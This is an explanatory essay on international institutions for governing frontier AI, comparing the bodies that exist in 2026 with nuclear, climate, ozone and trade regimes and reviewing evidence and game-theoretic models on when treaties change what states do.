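# Multilateral institutions for frontier AI and what they could borrow from nuclear, climate and trade regimes

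## What there is to coordinate, and the institutions that exist

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. Since 2023, governments and researchers have argued about whether states need a multilateral institution to oversee the work, meaning a standing arrangement among three or more states with agreed rules and usually a secretariat. Supporters tend to name their proposals after existing institutions. In spring 2023, OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", where superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the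 idea. Others preferred the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) recounts this history. By the time Klein and Patrick wrote, less than a year later, the search for one all-purpose body had already faded.

### Why one state cannot settle it alone

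Training and running a frontier model takes computing power (compute), mainly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips are bulky and expensive, and few firms can make them. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and no government can recall the copies afterwards.

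*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), by eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, sets out the argument from spillovers. By then, AI systems could reinvent dangerous chemicals and solve basic problems in synthetic biology, skills as useful for making poisons as for developing drugs. Such skills are called dual-use because they have both civilian and military or harmful uses. A country can regulate its own developers strictly and still be harmed by a model trained elsewhere under looser rules, because access to AI products and the damage from attacks or accidents both cross borders.

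Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and many more groups could afford it. A rule that covers only the current leaders would therefore contain a given dangerous capability for a few years at most.

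The measured evidence for international coordination on AI is weaker than the argument for it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a largely Chinese report from the World Internet Conference with a co-lead from Cambridge, gives a count of AI incidents that rises from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD monitor that draws on news reports, so they reflect press attention as well as harm. The report also cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 cyberattacks and similar incidents in the year to June 2024, including ones that didn't involve AI. Only 322, under 3%, hit more than one member state. Most everyday harm seems to stay within reach of ordinary domestic law. The case for international institutions rests on rare and severe events, of which there is fortunately little record.

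Rivalry is a harder problem than spillover. Suppose two states each host a leading developer, and thorough testing delays a release. Each government would like both developers to test, but would least like its own to be the only one waiting. If neither can see what the other is doing, both have a reason to hurry, even though both would prefer to go slower together. A state that hurries while others hold back is free-riding, because it benefits from their restraint without exercising any. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that opponents of AI regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness. The standard remedy is verification, in which other parties check that a state is keeping an agreement. Ho and colleagues expected adequate verification to be very difficult across the major geopolitical divides.

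The strength of the pressure depends on the net cost of safety work. A developer whose model damages its customers' systems suffers the consequences at home first, so some testing is worth doing whatever its rival does. But no developer has a private reason to do the additional testing that mainly protects people in other countries.

The United States and China are the most important pair of states here, and they do not even agree on what their rivalry consists of. By 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales to China of certain AI chips and of chipmaking equipment. The World Internet Conference report treats export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation on safety, while American officials defend them as a security measure.

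Another issue is how the gains from AI are shared. Few countries can pay for frontier development, and Ho and colleagues list ways in which the rest may lose out: models that work badly in their languages, prices they cannot afford, and access too limited for local firms to build on. Klein and Patrick thought in 2024 that diplomats were neglecting this issue, perhaps because poorer countries had few seats in the prominent forums. The emphasis changed once those countries had seats. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns on the European Journal of International Law's blog, reviews the statements that governments made at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The three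 writers thought access to the technology was the recurring theme that could produce actual commitments. An institution that offers nothing on access will probably struggle to recruit most countries.

### The nuclear, climate and trade regimes

The IAEA and the IPCC are each part of a regime, the set of treaties, bodies, rules and habits that govern one issue.

The nuclear regime deals with a dual-use technology, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna, with about 180 member states and a 35-member Board of Governors. Its main legal basis is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Under the NPT, the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China kept their nuclear weapons and agreed to negotiate disarmament. Every other party agreed not to have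 any and accepted safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspection for nuclear material. Almost every state joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Climate change is a clear case of a free-riding problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms everyone wherever it is emitted. In 1988 two UN agencies founded the IPCC, which assesses published research but does none of its own. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) followed in 1992, with a yearly conference of its parties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries only. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead uses pledge and review, in which states set their own targets, report on them and undergo review, without penalties. Nearly every state belongs to the agreement, but the United States left it for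 the second time in January 2026.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the success against which people measure climate agreements. Every UN member has ratified it, and it has its own scientific panels and a fund that helps poorer countries with the cost of switching. Production of the listed chemicals has fallen by roughly 99%, while the climate effort has mostly disappointed. The two are about as close to a controlled comparison as diplomacy provides, because both dealt with threats to the atmosphere and many of the same governments took them up within a few years of each other.

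The trade regime began with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments signed in 1947 with the tariff wars of the 1930s in recent memory. GATT was in effect a club, a group of states that reserves benefits for its members, in this case lower tariffs. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which now has more than 160 members, took over from GATT in 1995. It administers trade rules and decides disputes. Its court of appeal has heard no new case since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges.

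### What exists for AI in December 2026

A series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where twenty-eight countries, including China, agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. South Korea, France and India hosted later summits, and the next will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

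A network of national institutes that test AI models grew alongside the summits. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the network's British member, the AI Security Institute, announces the network's first joint guidance on testing and lists ten participants, which do not include China.

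The UN route was slower. After preparatory work by an advisory body of 39 experts, the General Assembly created two bodies in a single resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts and presented a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all states, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its output so far is an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator.

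Nine days after the Geneva meeting closed, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the organization global, although the signatories make up about 15% of the UN's membership. The founders include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, and, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Brazil and Ethiopia.

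Most recently, in September 2026, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for messages about AI incidents.

| Body | Since | Members | What it can do | Can it bind or inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
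| AI summit series | November 2023 | 28 nations at the first; varies with the host | Issue declarations, collect voluntary promises | No |
| Network of national AI institutes | 2024 | Nine states and the EU | Agree on methods for testing models | No |
| UN Panel | August 2025 | 40 experts | Assess evidence and report | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | August 2025; first met July 2026 | All UN members; nearly 170 states came | Discuss; co-chairs publish a summary | No |
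| WAICO | July 2026 | 29 founding states | Promote cooperation and access | A treaty, but with no reported power to inspect or penalise |
| US–China dialogue | September 2026 | Two states | Talk; exchange warnings, once the channel works | No |

No institution on this list can inspect a data centre or order a developer to stop. WAICO comes closest to having legal force. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls WAICO's founding agreement a treaty, so its members have obligations to the organisation. But the aims Xinhua quotes from the agreement, that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, do not commit anyone to anything an outsider could check. Binding AI law exists at the regional level. The EU's AI Act, for instance, carries fines, but it gives the EU no right to inspect an American or Chinese laboratory.

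### How the proposals divide up the work

Proposals in the 2023 debate went further than this. Ho and colleagues first identified eight functions, in two groups, and then considered which organisations could perform them. The scientific functions are conducting safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI jointly, and distributing access to it. The rule-making functions are setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models.

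From these they assembled four possible institutions, each with a precedent and a weak point:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, as the IPCC does. But the IPCC's assessment drew on 14,000 papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor them, along the lines of the IAEA or the International Civil Aviation Organization. Standard-setting is slow, the technology is fast, and states need a reason to join.
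- A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced systems and share them, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It could end up spreading the dangerous uses along with the good ones.
- An AI Safety Project would pool researchers and compute, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. It might not get access to the best models, and it could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

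The paper includes a grid that matches functions to purposes. According to the grid, common standards help to harmonise regulation and make AI safer but do nothing about rivalry between states, where the functions that clearly help are monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. Among the bodies that exist in 2026, the UN Panel is a fair approximation of the Commission, the network of institutes does a little of what the Safety Project would do, and WAICO promises something on access. No body monitors compliance, and inputs are controlled only through export restrictions that one side of the rivalry applies to the other.

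Maas and Villalobos reviewed the wider literature for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, and sorted 47 proposals for new AI institutions under seven models: scientific consensus, political consensus and norms, coordination of policy, enforcement, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. They treat emergency response as a separate model, which Ho and colleagues did not, and the message channel that the United States and China agreed on is a small first step in that direction. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" can want very different things, because the review lists the IAEA as an example of coordination, enforcement and emergency response, and Ho and colleagues also cite its nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for sharing technology.

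The review's summary table suggests that interest was greatest in enforcement, which has the longest list of proposed institutions. Its roughly sixteen entries include a registry of advanced chips and a bilateral US–China regime, while scientific consensus has three entries. Governments then mostly built institutions of other kinds, namely an assessment panel and several forums for discussion.

Klein and Patrick expected AI to get a regime complex, which they define as "a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements" with no one institution in charge of the others. Climate already has one, which by their count includes the Montreal Protocol, the IPCC, development banks and networks of cities. They gave three reasons why this form suits AI. Different bodies can work at the same time on the several jobs that need doing. Membership can vary with the job, so a universal forum can handle access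 while a few capable states handle more sensitive work. Work can also begin on voluntary terms, without waiting years for a treaty.

They acknowledged that overlapping bodies leave gaps and duplicate one another's work, and that a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found its own. Their warning example was cyberspace, where discord among the major powers left governance fragmented.

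This forecast has held up well. Six arrangements have appeared in three years, with different memberships and no hierarchy. None of the WAICO founders named by Xinhua and China Economic Review is in the network of institutes. Forum-shopping has also appeared, though in a polite form. The World Internet Conference report recommended a framework centred on the UN and also listed China's plan for WAICO among the contributions to global governance. Eight months later WAICO opened outside the UN system, and at the ceremony Guterres called it a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative.

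The idea of a regime complex is less satisfying as advice, because such a complex fills up wherever agreement is easy. Klein and Patrick wanted theirs to perform four functions: scientific understanding, common standards, shared benefits and collective security. Collective security would require rivals to accept limits and let others check them, and adding more forums does not make that more likely. Ho and colleagues had a related worry about like-minded states going ahead on their own. A small club decides faster, but the states it left out may be harder to bring in later. The United States and China each account for half of the problem in frontier AI, so a club that lacks one of them leaves that half out.

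## When international agreements have changed what states do

Proposals to copy the IAEA or the Montreal Protocol assume that the original changed how states behaved. There are more than 250,000 international treaties, but researchers have checked very few of them for such effects. The largest review of this research appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. Steven Hoffman, a global health law specialist at York University in Canada, led the review and summarised it in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years, his team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. The team based its main calculations on the 82 better studies.

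*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, explains for policymakers how a research team combined studies of treaties' effects and what it found. The original studies measured different things, from trade flows to child labour, so the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. It could then average across studies in six fields: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable effect in the other five fields.

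The contrast was sharp even on social questions. GATT membership was associated with less child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more and had the worst record of any treaty in the review. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

The team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency rules, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Treaties negotiated in large forums tended to do worse than those from small ones, perhaps because each additional government wants something softened, though the researchers call this pattern only suggestive.

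These findings are discouraging for anyone designing an AI treaty at the UN, but this kind of synthesis can miss important effects. A Z-statistic measures how confidently researchers can distinguish an effect from zero, not how much the effect matters. A treaty that slightly changed trade flows across thousands of observations can score very well, while one that stopped two countries from building a nuclear bomb would score near zero. An AI treaty that prevented a rare disaster might look just as ineffective by this method.

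The review also covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the nearest precedent for a deal between Washington and Beijing. As Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, "no measurable effect" can mean either that a treaty failed or that too few people have studied it well. This evidence does not fully support their advice that treaties without enforcement are probably not worth the effort.

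The result on enforcement deserves more weight because the researchers' published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement among the planned comparisons. But governments choose which treaties include penalties. If they include them mainly in agreements they already take seriously, the penalties could reflect that commitment and do little to create it.

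The timing of the effects points to a similar problem. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured change from signing, much smaller ones when they measured from ratification, and none when they measured from the treaty's entry into force. Hoffman's team concludes that negotiating and signing change governments' attitudes, and that treaties' legal mechanisms add little. The same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they had already decided to change course.

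### High compliance and shallow promises

In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, were more optimistic about treaties. They observed that states keep most of their international commitments with very little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, weak administrations, or social and economic upheaval. They therefore favored help, consultation and openness over punishment, which they considered costly and harmful to relations.

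In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply with their treaties but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that rehearses as much as ever, but she misses that her orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, if states mostly sign treaties that require what they were going to do anyway, compliance will be high and enforcement will look unnecessary.

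Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of two trading states to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Without a treaty, each state would set tariffs of 100%. Under a treaty that lowers tariffs, either state can gain by cheating until the other suspends its own concessions in response. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts require longer suspensions, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the treaty. At an interest rate of 5%, even the threat of a permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

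Their historical evidence fits the model fairly well. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at what the two sides already had or were building. The next one, SALT II, allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. Trade commitments did become deeper, and enforcement grew with them. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and the WTO removed that veto.

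Downs and colleagues also dispute the idea that breaches are mostly innocent. Japan deliberately, and often secretly, violated the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships. The United States missed most of the violations and did little about those it knew of. Openness alone would not have secured compliance, because other states also had to respond to violations.

The problem with the argument is that a sceptic can dismiss almost any treaty that states keep as shallow. Downs and colleagues come close to doing this. They admit that the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms made deep cuts with no provision for punishment, but they discount all three because the Soviet system was collapsing. That explanation is not entirely convincing, since the missile treaty dates from 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended.

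Even so, the warning applies directly to AI. An agreement that required only the safety testing developers already do for their own sake would have high compliance but change nothing. Judging an agreement's effect therefore requires an estimate of what states would have done without it.

### The best estimate for the nuclear treaty

Researchers have tried hardest to produce such an estimate for the NPT. Defenders of the treaty often start from its record, but crediting the treaty for every country without a bomb overstates its effect, because most would never have built one anyway. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn in fifty years, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject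 to the treaty and its safeguards.

A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the treaty's effect has also been hard to measure statistically. Some states had no interest in nuclear weapons and lost nothing by joining. Others wanted them but gave up the idea under pressure from allies or in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. In other states, a later government regretted joining but found that leaving would attract too much attention. All these states look alike in the data, and those with nuclear ambitions have good reason to hide them. Of 13 earlier quantitative studies, six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

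The most careful attempt to get round the problem is a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then matched pairs of cases (one country in one year) that were very similar on this and other measures, except that only one country had joined the treaty. In the matched data, a country outside the NPT had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, nearly six times the 1.14% chance for a member.

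Matching can only correct for what researchers can measure, and secret ambitions are hard to measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their finding. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone will ever settle the causal question. The finding does not contradict Hoffman's, since the effect of one treaty may not show up in the average for a whole field.

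The estimate has two limits as a guide to an AI treaty. First, NPT membership came with inspections, civilian technology, alliances, and powerful states prepared to use sanctions or force. The 5.5-point difference combines the effects of all of these, so it can't show how much each contributed. Second, the estimate concerns discouraging countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals, so its success with other countries is poor evidence that a treaty could hold back the states leading in frontier AI, whose restraint matters most.

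### Coordination and free-riding

Some agreements need no enforcement because each party wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. If most laboratories report their test results in one format, for example, each laboratory is better off using that format than a different one. Such coordination problems differ from free-riding problems, in which each party prefers to leave the work to others, however many of them are doing it.

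The economist Scott Barrett has spent much of his career on the difference between enforcing cooperation and coordinating. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on one of his articles, gives his general finding that states find enforcement hard and coordination fairly easy. His best example is the eradication of smallpox. While smallpox persisted elsewhere, vaccinating enough people to eliminate it at home was not worth the cost for a single country. Once every other country was doing it, the last one gained by joining, because the disease would then be gone and everybody could stop vaccinating.

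Coordination is part of what governments want from AI institutions. The network of national AI institutes could agree on joint testing guidance without any power to punish members, because they all benefit from comparable results. Delaying the release of a powerful model, however, is a free-riding problem, because one country bears the burden of a delay that protects every country.

Nobody knows the exact level of capability at which AI systems would become catastrophically dangerous. If states did know, each would want to stay below that level provided the others did, and diplomats would only need to coordinate. Barrett finds that uncertainty about where such a threshold lies brings back the problem of free-riding, because each state can hope that its own next step will be harmless.

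The distinction also helps to explain why trade treaties did so well in Hoffman's review. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, point out that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free-riding than cooperation on climate. A government that breaks a trade deal can lose access to its partners' markets, whereas nobody can exclude a polluter from a stable climate. AI has features of both, because a group of states can withhold chips, model access and technical help from outsiders, but outsiders still benefit from the safety that the group's restraint produces.

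### How many states would restrain themselves

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) calculates how large a coalition can hold together when states can free-ride. In the simplest version, a state that restrains itself loses *c* and gives a benefit *b* to every state, including itself. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets *kb* − *c*, and every other state gets *kb*. Since *b* is smaller than *c*, no state gains by acting alone. States that act together break even or better once *kb* reaches *c*, and the coalition that lasts is the smallest one that meets this condition.

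Suppose there are a hundred identical states, and each one that restrains itself loses *c* = 10 and gives every state, itself included, *b* = 3. Three states acting together would each get 9 − 10 = −1, so they would not act. Four would each get 12 − 10 = 2. If one of the four left, the other three would be better off giving up, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 2 to zero, so it stays. A fifth state would get 15 − 10 = 5 by joining but already gets 12 without joining, so it stays out. Four states therefore restrain themselves and 96 free-ride, although each of the hundred would get 290 if they all took part.

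A larger treaty would fail because its members could not credibly threaten to abandon it. Suppose ten states have joined and are getting 20 each. If one leaves, the remaining nine get 17 each if they carry on and nothing if they stop, so they carry on. The leaver now gets 27 instead of 20, and the other members can see that it gained by leaving.

The most uncomfortable result comes when restraint becomes more valuable. The table changes only *b*, keeping the cost at 10 and the number of states at 100.

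| Benefit *b* to each state when one state restrains itself | States that restrain themselves | Total gain they achieve | Total gain if all 100 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1005 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,160 | 29,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 1,180 | 59,000 |

Every state joins a global agreement when there is almost nothing to gain from it, but when an agreement would be worth a great deal, only a handful join and the world gets a few per cent of the possible benefit. Barrett applies this reasoning to the Montreal Protocol. He argues that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals was so valuable to industrial countries relative to its cost that each would have wanted one even if no other country followed, so the treaty had less to add than its reputation suggests. States have more reason to join if members can make it expensive to stay outside, for example with trade penalties.

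Barrett's model also bears on the earlier dispute about compliance. He accepts the Chayeses' point and assumes that states keep every treaty they sign, but the coalition is still just as small. A member that cheats does no more harm than one that leaves, so a treaty that can stop states from leaving can also stop them from cheating. The limiting problem is that states stay out, and international law does not oblige any of them to join. This reasoning depends on Barrett's assumption that every state can see what the others are doing. A state that leaves an AI agreement has to announce it, but a member could train a forbidden model in secret.

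### When two states hold most of the capability

Treating all states as identical describes frontier AI poorly. Suppose instead that two of the hundred states do nearly all the dangerous work. Each of the two still loses 10 by restraining itself, but its restraint now gives 8 to every state, including itself. Restraint by the other 98 adds almost nothing. If only one of the two restrains itself, it gets 8 − 10 = −2. If both do, each gets 16 − 10 = 6, and every other state gets 16.

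If both leaders sign, they secure nearly the whole benefit, whereas four of the identical states secured 4% of it. The agreement is also stable, because if either leader quits, the other does too, and both fall from 6 to zero. But each leader has a veto, because no coalition of the remaining states can make up for its absence. Even a treaty with 98 members and great legitimacy would have very little effect if neither leader joined.

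The pair's agreement is also more fragile than these numbers suggest, because an advantage gained in a race may last. A leader that cheats secretly gets 8 a year instead of 6, but loses the 6 when the other side finds out and stops cooperating. If discovery takes a few months, the leader loses more than it gains. But this calculation treats every year alike. If a year of hidden work gave the cheater a lasting lead worth more to it than the agreement, the other side couldn't undo the damage by ending all cooperation. Quick detection would then matter more than a severe penalty.

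The concentration may not last either, because the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling. As other states and companies reach the capabilities that the leaders agreed to hold back, the benefit of the leaders' restraint shrinks. In the example, that benefit starts at 8, and once it falls below 5, the two can no longer cover their costs without a third member.

Economists disagree about whether inequality between states generally helps them cooperate. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) modelled two types of country, one more sensitive to pollution than the other, and found that this difference did not make stable coalitions any larger. Any that held together were very small. Other modellers, who let the countries that gain most pay those that gain least, have found large and stable coalitions even where the stakes are high. If they are right, the leading AI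 states' offers to other states could matter as much as their demands, though payments only help if the leading states want an agreement.

### What an analogy can prove

Models show which obstacles to expect but leave out most of what makes real institutions succeed or fail, which is why so many writers on AI turn to the nuclear record. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so, on subjects from early secrecy around fission to safety rules for nuclear power stations.

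Hatz first lists the objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon. Software is hard to detect. Private companies dominate AI, while governments ran nuclear development from early on. AI also changes fast and in directions that are hard to predict. Finally, people disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas few disputed the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

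She replies that the analogy has uses that don't depend on AI resembling nuclear technology. Decades of work on deterrence and arms races produced precise terms for strategic situations, which also help to describe how AI differs. The history also offers warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way of locking in American dominance, and any AI proposal that freezes one country's lead is likely to meet the same objection. Finally, because serious officials once considered handing the most powerful technology of their time to an international body, a similar idea for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd.

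Hatz is right that differences between nuclear technology and AI can be informative. It is useful, for example, to know why inspectors can count uranium but not software. But her sample is biased toward the analogy because she included only works that examine a nuclear case and draw recommendations for AI from it. Researchers who thought the comparison worthless had little reason to write such a paper.

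Hatz's defence of the analogy also doesn't cover the way politicians mostly use it. When they call for an "IAEA for AI", they treat the agency as a template, but she reports that most works on the idea stress the agency's limits and the differences between nuclear technology and AI. Several authors she reviews add that nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the NPT or with different institutions.

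A single case can show that a mechanism worked under particular conditions, but it cannot prove that a copy of the institution would work. The useful comparison is between those conditions and the ones that hold for AI.

### Conditions for borrowing a mechanism

Agreements on shared methods can do without much of what follows. Agreements on restraint probably need nearly all of it. A mechanism borrowed for AI is more likely to change what states do if:

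1. It asks for something that states would not have done anyway.
2. Each state wants to do its part once the others do theirs, or the designers have found a way to make that true.
3. The states whose restraint makes the difference take part. For frontier AI that means the United States and China now, and probably others within a few years.
4. The other members can discover a breach before it has paid off.
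5. A breach costs the violator more than it gains, and the members who have to respond are better off responding than looking away.
6. Members receive something that outsiders do not, and it is worth having even for a country with no frontier developer of its own.
7. Members can revise the terms about as fast as the technology changes.

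## Shared scientific assessment

Scientific assessment requires less of governments than any other mechanism they could borrow for AI, because nobody has to stop doing anything. Experts review the research on a question, report what it supports and how strongly, and give the result to every state at the same time. States benefit later, when they negotiate limits, because they are unlikely to accept limits on a danger if they disagree about whether it exists.

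### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments are the members of the IPCC, but scientists write its reports. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide whether they want the report and set its scope, schedule and budget. They already argue over wording at this stage. De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes in *Governmental Approval* how oil-producing countries opposed the term "fossil fuel" in outlines.

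Governments and observer organisations nominate authors for IPCC reports. The IPCC's Bureau, whose members the governments elect, selects the authors and tries to balance disciplines, regions and scientific views. Each team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

IPCC authors send their first draft to outside experts for review, normally for eight weeks. They send the second to both experts and governments, for at least eight weeks. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with every comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The process is very labour-intensive. For one volume of the 2007 assessment, by the IPCC's count, 176 lead authors cited over 8,000 publications and received more than 40,000 comments from 1,181 experts and 41 governments.

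Governments accept the full report without debating its wording, but their delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers, the short part that ministers might read, line by line. This session usually lasts a week, and the authors attend. When a few delegations object to a sentence, they may settle the matter informally with the authors. Larger disputes go to a separate group with two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody objects any longer. If objections remain, the delegates can record the disagreement or delete the sentence. They can hardly rewrite it against the authors' will, because the summary has to match the underlying chapters.

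A full cycle of reports takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

### What approval buys and what it costs

Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all the world's governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". This ownership is the main argument for government approval, because a government that has agreed to a sentence in the IPCC will find it awkward to dispute the same sentence in climate negotiations a few months later. Campaigners also cite the approved summaries as evidence when they take governments to court.

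Governments' ownership of the findings is weaker than Pachauri suggested. In 2018 the United States joined in approving the summary of a report on 1.5 °C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. At the next climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Approval has some value because it makes findings embarrassing to disown, but a government that doesn't mind the embarrassment can still disown them.

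One drawback of government approval is that it can make summaries more cautious. De Pryck describes a fight in 2014 over a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Several governments objected to both because they were relevant to policy and the Paris Agreement was being negotiated. Some authors complained afterwards that they had taken part in a summary *by* policymakers. But authors also have some power. The philosopher John Broome, an author in that cycle, recalls that delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice when the authors threatened to resign. The two sides reached agreement the next day.

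Shared assessment also takes time, and governments can deliberately delay it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current cycle reports that governments failed at five sessions to agree on delivery dates for the main reports. Some want the reports in 2028, in time for a scheduled review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief reported from the March 2026 session, which also ended in deadlock, that China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among those wanting a later date, arguing that developing countries need more time to review the reports. The concern about capacity is fair, but a later date would mean that some of the reports missed the progress review.

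### The ozone panels, and whether assessment moved policy

The Montreal Protocol has smaller panels, which cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Scientists write and approve the panels' summaries without line-by-line editing by governments. The treaty requires its parties to review their controls at least every four years, based on the panels' reports.

The original 1987 treaty required industrial countries to halve their output of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Two years later the panels reported that this would not stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and that industry could replace the chemicals in most uses. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase the chemicals out completely and extended the treaty to two others that the scientists had singled out.

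That is about as strong as evidence of this kind gets, because the decision followed the findings quickly and matched them in detail. The IPCC's strongest example is probably the 1.5 °C report, which found that holding warming to that level meant cutting global carbon dioxide emissions to net zero around 2050. Within three years, Britain and the European Union had made net zero by 2050 a legal target. But these are promises about the distant future, and global emissions have kept rising.

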